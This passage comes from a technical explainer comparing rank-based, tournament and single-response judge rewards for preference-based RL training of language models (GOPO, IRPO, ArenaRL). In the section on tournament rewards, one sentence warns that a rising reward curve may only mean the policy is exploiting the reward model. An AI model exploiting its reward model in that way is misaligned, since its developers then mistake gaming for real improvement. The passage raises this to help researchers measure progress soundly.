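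Win rates can still amplify noise if the method standardises them, as Pref-GRPO does. Suppose eight images are equally good and every verdict is a coin flip. Some images will win more matches than others by chance, and dividing by the standard deviation turns those differences into full-sized advantages. If the developer only subtracted the mean, this group's advantages would be about 58% as large as those of a group with a clear order. Letting the judge declare ties would reduce them further.

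Ranks also change the objective. With eight responses, a response's expected advantage is

$$1.53\,\big(P(\text{ranks higher})-P(\text{ranks lower})\big),$$

where the opponent comes from the policy itself. Apart from the constant, this is what ordinary GRPO rewards in groups of two. In the earlier example, where X scores 10 one time in five and 0 otherwise and Y always scores 1, ordinary GRPO switches to X once groups are large. Rank-based training favours Y at every group size, so it would suppress a risky kind of response that is occasionally excellent. This may be a good trade when large scores are usually the reward model's mistakes, and a bad one when they mark real breakthroughs.

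In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) argue that because reward models learn from comparisons, they are better at ordering responses than at measuring the gaps between them, so training should use only the order. Their method needs no tournament. A reward model scores each response as usual, and the responses are then ranked by score. The best response gets an advantage of +2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced between them.

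They compared the rank-based version with GRPO in groups of eight, with GPT-5 as the final judge. When an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to summarise posts, the rank-based version's win rate was between 52% and 61% at every checkpoint and sampling temperature. On general chat, its win rate ranged from 46% to 59% and was below half in 5 of 24 comparisons. It generally reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

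Some of that speed may come from the size of the advantages rather than the use of ranks. In groups of eight, advantages from +2 to −2 are 31% larger than standardised ones, which makes the KL penalty relatively weaker. Choi and colleagues confirm that their policy moves away from the reference model faster, but they compare the two methods after equal numbers of steps instead of at equal KL divergence. Scaling the rank-based advantages to run from +1.53 to −1.53 would remove the difference in size.

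A tournament reward also doesn't show whether the model is improving. The average win rate in a round-robin is always 50%, and the best response in each group gets the top reward even if the whole group has become worse. Yang and colleagues therefore used their reward curve only to check that the software was working, and measured progress on a separate benchmark. GOPO keeps the original scores, so a developer can still plot them, but a rising curve may only mean that the policy is exploiting the reward model.

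### Improving the separate scores

The alternative to a tournament is a judge that gives better scores. *IRPO* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to write a short critique of a single response and then score that response. The training data still consists of pairs, but the judge sees each response separately and produces several critiques of it, each with a score. In one version, a critique of the preferred response earns a reward of 1 if its score is above the rejected response's average score, and −1 otherwise. The rule is reversed for critiques of the rejected response.

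Song and colleagues' judge learns from comparisons but then scores each response separately, so scoring eight responses takes eight calls. On JudgeBench, a test made of difficult pairs, the 32-billion-parameter judge was right 74.7% of the time, while the best pairwise judge in the comparison reached 78.4%. Combining eight scores per response raised their judge's accuracy to 79.1%, but that takes 64 calls for a group of eight, more than the 56 in a round-robin that compares each pair in both orders. They also report that training a policy with their judge worked at least as well as training with pairwise judges. They had removed pairs with weak preferences from the judge's training data, so it had little practice with near ties, which are common in a group of similar responses.

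Separate scores might do better in the other studies too if they used as many calls as the tournaments. The 56 calls in ArenaRL's round-robin could score each of the eight responses seven times. If the noise is independent from one call to the next, averaging seven scores would raise the 75% accuracy in the first example to 88%. ArenaRL and Reasoning Arena scored each response only once when they tested separate scores. Tournament-GRPO tested a version that used 40 to 56 calls per group to score each report on five to seven criteria. It still did worse than comparing every pair, but it never repeated a question, so it doesn't show how much averaging would help. Neither averaging nor a tournament would remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers.
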